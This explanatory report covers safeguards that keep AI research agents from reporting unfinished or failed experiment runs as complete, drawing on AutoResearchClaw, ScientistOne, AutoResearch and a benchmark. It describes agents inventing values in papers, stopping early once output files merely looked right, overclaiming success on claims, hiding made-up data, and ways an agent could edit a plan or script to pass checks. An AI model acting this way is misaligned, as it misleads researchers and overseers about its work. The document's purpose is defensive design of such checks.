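The checker saves the file and the entry behind each certified number, which often identifies the run. If the pipeline also kept that run's exit status and planned length, someone could use them to check whether the run had finished.

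## Checks that keep unfinished runs from being reported as finished

The simplest safeguard is a short program that compares the planned runs with the completed ones. The version below is an illustration and doesn't come from any published system.

```
ILLUSTRATION

plan = every planned run, with its method, seed and number of steps
make the plan read-only before the first run starts

for each run in the plan, and again for each retry:
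    delete the run's old result file, if there is one
    start the script and wait for it to end
    add to the log: method, seed, exit code, reason for ending,
                    steps done, steps planned

a run is COMPLETED if, in its latest attempt,
    the exit code is 0
    and the reason for ending is "finished"
    and steps done = steps planned
    and a new result file exists

for each method in the plan:
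    if at least one run is COMPLETED:
        print the mean and standard deviation of the COMPLETED runs
    otherwise:
        print "MISSING"
    print the number COMPLETED and the number planned
    for each run that is not COMPLETED:
        print its seed, "MISSING" and the reason for ending
```

In the earlier example, three of five seeds finished, with scores of 71, 72 and 73. Suppose seed 4 crashed because its loss became infinite or NaN, and seed 5 crashed because the disk was full. The log would look like this.

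| Seed | Exit code | Reason for ending | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Finished | 100 of 100 | 71 |
| 2 | 0 | Finished | 100 of 100 | 72 |
| 3 | 0 | Finished | 100 of 100 | 73 |
| 4 | 1 | Loss not finite | 38 of 100 | MISSING |
| 5 | 1 | Disk full | 61 of 100 | MISSING |

The program would print 72.0 ± 1.0 for three of five seeds, followed by a line for each missing seed. It counts only completed runs, so it computes the interval with n = 3, and the method's lead over the baseline's 70 is no longer significant.

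The reasons for ending also show which seed to rerun. Somebody can free disk space and run seed 5 again, while seed 4 stays in the paper as a failure of the method. If the rerun scores 60, the average of the four completed seeds drops to 69.0, below the baseline.

Taking the list of runs from the plan catches runs that nobody launched, deleting old files removes stale scores, and comparing the steps completed with the steps planned exposes a run that stopped early but returned exit code 0. The plan is read-only so that an agent that finished three of five runs can't remove the other two from the plan and report three of three.

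The program should run outside the agent's control, and the pipeline should copy its output straight into the results table. If the writing model has to type in the number of seeds itself, it can still use the five listed in the plan instead of the number that finished.

### AutoResearchClaw's register of measured values

AutoResearchClaw, one of the five systems in the audit by Meng and colleagues, restricts which numbers a paper can contain. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a register that the system builds from its experiment results before drafting. The register holds the mean and standard deviation for each condition and the score of every seed.

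The system fills its results tables from the register and gives them to the writing model, which can read the register but can't change it. A program then extracts every number from the draft and looks for it in the register under the condition the draft names. If any number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the system rejects the paper. In other sections, the program replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder.

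This should stop a model from inventing scores for the two crashed seeds, but it may not catch a false seed count. The average of 72.0 would pass as a genuine value. The register would contain three scores for the method, enough to show that three seeds finished, but Liu and colleagues don't list the planned number of seeds or the exit statuses among its contents.

The developers tested the system with and without its main components on ten machine learning topics. They ran each version three times per topic and kept the best-scoring result, then checked the selected papers by hand for invented values.

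| Version | Topics with a finished paper | Papers scoring at least 5 out of 10 | Invented values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10 of 10 | 3 | None found |
| Without the register | 10 of 10 | 5 | Found in 3 of the 5 |
| Without repair of failed runs | 6 of 10 | 1 | None found |

This is the most direct evidence that a register works, but it is limited. If three flawed papers were distributed at random between two groups of ten, all three would land in the group without the register about one time in ten. The complete system was also close to guaranteed a clean result, because it rejects drafts with unmatched numbers. It is more informative that at least three of the ten papers written without the register contained invented values.

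Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the register, but they label the version without it "w/o Verification", so that version may also have lacked the system's citation checks. The invented values appeared in no measurement record, so they were fabricated. The test didn't count papers that reported real numbers from unfinished runs.

### Repairing failed runs and using partial ones

AutoResearchClaw also tries to repair failed experiments. It reads the error, generates a fix and reruns the code, until the code works or the repair budget runs out. A panel of three models then discusses the results, and the system decides whether to write the paper, refine the experiment or return to the hypothesis with the failure recorded as evidence.

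Without the repair step, the system finished papers on only six of the ten topics. Liu and colleagues note that these six were disproportionately easy. The same kind of selection biases an average over surviving seeds, and here it makes the average quality of the six papers hard to compare with the rest. The repair step could also shrink experiments to fit the time limit, which is five to ten minutes by default.

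To prepare for interruptions, the instructions for writing experiment code also require the script to run every condition once before it tries further settings. Suppose a plan has three conditions with five seeds each, but there is only time for five runs. Completing one condition first would leave nothing to compare it with, whereas running each condition once first leaves at least one score for all three. This is sensible, but Liu and colleagues don't measure its effect separately.

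In an outside test, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026, *ResearchFlow-Eval*) gave nine research systems a project on decoding movement from brain recordings. AutoResearchClaw failed at the same pipeline stage in both of its runs, first because of a missing import and then because it misidentified the dataset. Two runs on one project are too few to show how well the repair step works in general, but it should be able to fix an error like a missing import. In the first run, at least, the system didn't report success on any of the project's ten required claims.

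The register is also limited because it compares a paper only with the system's own measurements. The score of about 1.5 million that Meng and colleagues found in one AutoResearchClaw paper would pass this check, because the system had actually computed that number.

### ScientistOne's evidence tags

ScientistOne, the system built by Meng and colleagues, tracks sources while it writes. It starts with a plain-text outline of the paper in which every factual claim is tagged with a line in a log, an entry in a score file, an ablation result or a reference.

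A program checks that everything the tags point to exists and that the main score matches the best run. Each baseline figure needs a source or the label "ESTIMATED". A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the system rewrites the outline. The system repeats these steps until the outline stops improving, then writes the paper one section at a time.

Rewording can introduce new errors, so a component called the Claim Verifier compares the draft with the sources again. The system corrects or removes claims that fail. It also strips the tags from the final text, so a reader with only the PDF can't follow them.

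In 15 papers, the verifier found a matching log entry for 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%). The developers inspected the other 12 numbers and judged that at most four were real mismatches. However, the system had already used the same verifier to correct its drafts, so a high rate was to be expected. The rate also comes from the complete system and doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

The check allows a difference of 5%, which is large for this purpose. A reported average of 72.0 could match any value between roughly 68.5 and 75.5, which includes the score of each completed seed in the example and even the baseline's 70. A tag could therefore point to the wrong run and still pass.

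Whether a verifier can detect a missing seed depends largely on what the averaging script logs. If the script writes only "72.0", the tag leads to a correct number with no sign that two seeds are missing. If it writes "72.0, 3 of 5 seeds", the verifier can compare the seed count with the paper.

The verifier also passed one paper that described a search guided by a language model, although the paper's code never called one. Meng and colleagues found the mismatch in their own audit, which used separate checks.

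### AutoResearch's ledger of stale results

A tag can go out of date if somebody reruns an experiment after the system has written about it. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, describe a ledger that records which claims depend on which results. (Despite the similar name, this is a separate system from AutoResearchClaw.)

The ledger marks every run as created, successful, failed or invalidated. A result is "live" unless somebody has rejected or replaced it, its run has failed or become invalid, or it was calculated from another result that is no longer live. Each claim has one or more support sets, which are groups of results that together are enough to back it. The claim stays live as long as

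- every result in at least one support set is live, and
- every other result that the claim requires is live.

If a claim loses its support, the ledger marks it as stale and blocks the sentences linked to it. The system can't export a manuscript that contains a blocked sentence.

If a paper claims that a method averages 72.0 over five seeds, the claim's support set should contain all five results. If the runs for seeds 4 and 5 fail, the set is no longer live and the claim becomes stale. If somebody had instead entered each result as a separate support, one surviving seed would be enough to keep the claim live. And if somebody entered only the three results that exist, the ledger would show the claim as fully supported, because it has no record that two more were expected.

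Kumar and colleagues used simulated projects to measure the effect of such mistakes. When all the links were correct, the ledger identified the affected claims in all 815 simulated revisions. Deleting 5% of the links let through 17.2% of the statements that should have been blocked, and entering every joint support set as separate supports let through 57.1%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the ledger on 13 real corrections to scientific software. It flagged the outdated statement in all 13 cases, and accepted the statement again once it pointed to the new result. But the developers had written the links themselves and used a fixed program in place of a research agent. Each statement also carried an explicit marker naming the old result. So these tests show that the ledger's rules work as intended, but not that an agent would enter the right links. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge these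 limits and have designed a larger study with real agents and independent annotators, but they haven't run it.

The published rules also have a gap. They exclude results from failed runs, but a run that somebody kills may never be labeled "failed" and could stay marked as created. An accepted result from such a run could still support a claim in the manuscript. The pipeline is meant to link results only to successful runs, which would close the gap if it always worked, but even a "successful" run may not have completed its planned number of steps.

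### Conditions for starting the next stage

Agents sometimes move on before an experiment has finished. Jiang and colleagues saw this while piloting their benchmark, which takes a system through seven stages, from literature review to finished paper, with a 72-hour budget.

Some pilot runs ended as soon as the output files had the required form, after using about 1% of their budget. Claude Code ended its turn to wait for background experiments and never resumed. The rules also allowed a system to start the next stage before finishing the current one, which could result in a short paper.

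Jiang and colleagues then tightened the instructions:

- The system has to fix its claims and their success criteria before the experiments start.
- It has to work on one claim at a time, until it meets the criterion or has used 90% of the budget.
- It can enter the next stage only when the current one is complete and all its required files exist.
- It has to keep checking on background jobs, which are no longer a valid reason to stop.

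Most of these rules depend on the agent's cooperation. The software enforces the overall time limit and, at the end, checks that the process exited normally, that the required files aren't empty and that no protected file has changed. It doesn't enforce the order of the claims or the 90% rule. A check for non-empty files wouldn't have helped much in the pilots, where the files already looked right.

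The study didn't measure the rate of early stopping before and after the changes. Jiang and colleagues describe the new instructions as a partial remedy, and the scored runs support that. Claude Code didn't keep strictly to one claim at a time, by its own account. Codex, running GPT-5.5, ended its first run after 0.30 hours, or 0.4% of the budget, although it had reported none of its claims as achieved.

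Setting the claims early also helps only if they are broad enough. GPT-5.6 Sol reported success on eight of the ten required claims in its first run, but the original judge confirmed only three. One rejected claim was that the decoder still works when the recording loses most of its neurons. The benchmark required a test with 20% of the neurons left, but the agent had tested only with 70%.

The agent had written its own claims and couldn't see the benchmark's criteria, so it may have finished everything it planned. If so, a program that compares runs with the plan would have found nothing missing.

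### Discarding partial results or disclosing them

When a check finds that runs are missing, the pipeline can either discard the partial results or report them and state what is missing. Published tests of these systems don't compare the two policies directly, but they give some idea of the drawbacks of each.

AutoResearchClaw does not draft a paper unless the earlier stages have produced a usable measurement. In a test of seven levels of human involvement on ten topics, 13 of the 70 runs failed to produce a valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at this check. Some lacked a software library or couldn't load a dataset. Others had plans so ambitious that only a tiny fraction of the conditions finished.

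Liu and colleagues think the block is right as a safety measure but note that it treats all these causes alike. They have proposed, but not yet implemented, letting the system write a draft that states the cause at the top and again in the limitations section.

Discarding keeps misleading numbers out of the paper without relying on readers to notice a caveat. But in the five-seed example, it would throw away three valid scores and the finding that the method diverged on one seed. Over many projects, it would also favour methods that are easy to run, because unstable ones would rarely get a paper.

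Treating partial results as worthless could also make agents less honest, because it gives them more reason to hide a crash or shrink the plan. Yang and colleagues' comparison of prompts gives this some support, since agents concealed made-up data less often when their instructions let them stop.

Disclosure preserves the information but doesn't remove the bias in the average. The label can also get lost when somebody quotes the abstract or a model summarises the paper. Disclosure also makes it possible to turn almost any abandoned project into a paper, which is a concern when an AutoResearchClaw run costs only about $3 to $15.

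On balance, disclosure is the better policy when only some of the planned runs have finished. The paper should give the number of completed runs right next to the average and shouldn't draw conclusions that depend on the missing runs. A score from the middle of a training run can appear in a learning curve with its step number, but not in a table of final results. If no run finished, the paper has no result to report, though a short note on what failed could save others from repeating it.

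Graders can encourage disclosure. In the rubric used by Jiang and colleagues, a complete experiment with a negative result gets three points out of four for completion, while substantial work that lacks a key comparison gets two. Missing work gets a low score and stays in the average, so a system can't improve its grade by leaving work out. A sample rubric from Liu and colleagues explicitly ranks a small but honest number of seeds, with the variation reported, above a single run.

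### Runs that only look complete

A status check can miss an unfinished run if the script suppresses its own errors. Suppose a script trains a model and tests it on three datasets, and the test loop catches any error and moves on to the next dataset. The model scores 80 on the first dataset and 76 on the second, but the third fails to load. The script saves the average of the two scores, 78, and returns exit code 0, which indicates success.

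The log would show 100 of 100 steps, a normal ending and a new result file, so the example program would count the run as completed. If the model would have scored 54 on the third dataset, the correct average would be 70.

A better check would also count the outputs, for example by requiring a stored prediction for every test question in every dataset. A program that the agent can't edit should do the counting. AutoResearchClaw partly follows this principle by having experiments report their results through a read-only module. The agent can't rewrite the module, but a script could still pass it an average over only two datasets.

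A status check also misses a fix that changes the method for only the crashed seeds, because all five runs then count as completed. Saving a hash of the code and settings with each run would reveal the difference.

Other runs finish properly but measure nothing useful. One AutoResearchClaw project compared eight cross-validation methods and recorded exactly zero bias and zero variance for all of them. The system's checks flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The paper then passed the check against the register because the run had actually produced those zeros.

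In another run on the same topic, the system received scripted human guidance to check that the methods produced different results. The methods differed measurably in that run, and its paper scored 8 out of 10 instead of 4.

Catching such cases takes a reviewer who understands what the experiment is for. In the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, a language model reads the code, logs and results, and is instructed to give no weight to an exit code alone. But this judgement is less consistent than a status check. On the same first set of runs, one judge credited the systems with meeting 14 of 90 claims, and another credited them with five. A status check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so it makes sense to run it first and have the reviewer concentrate on the runs that pass.
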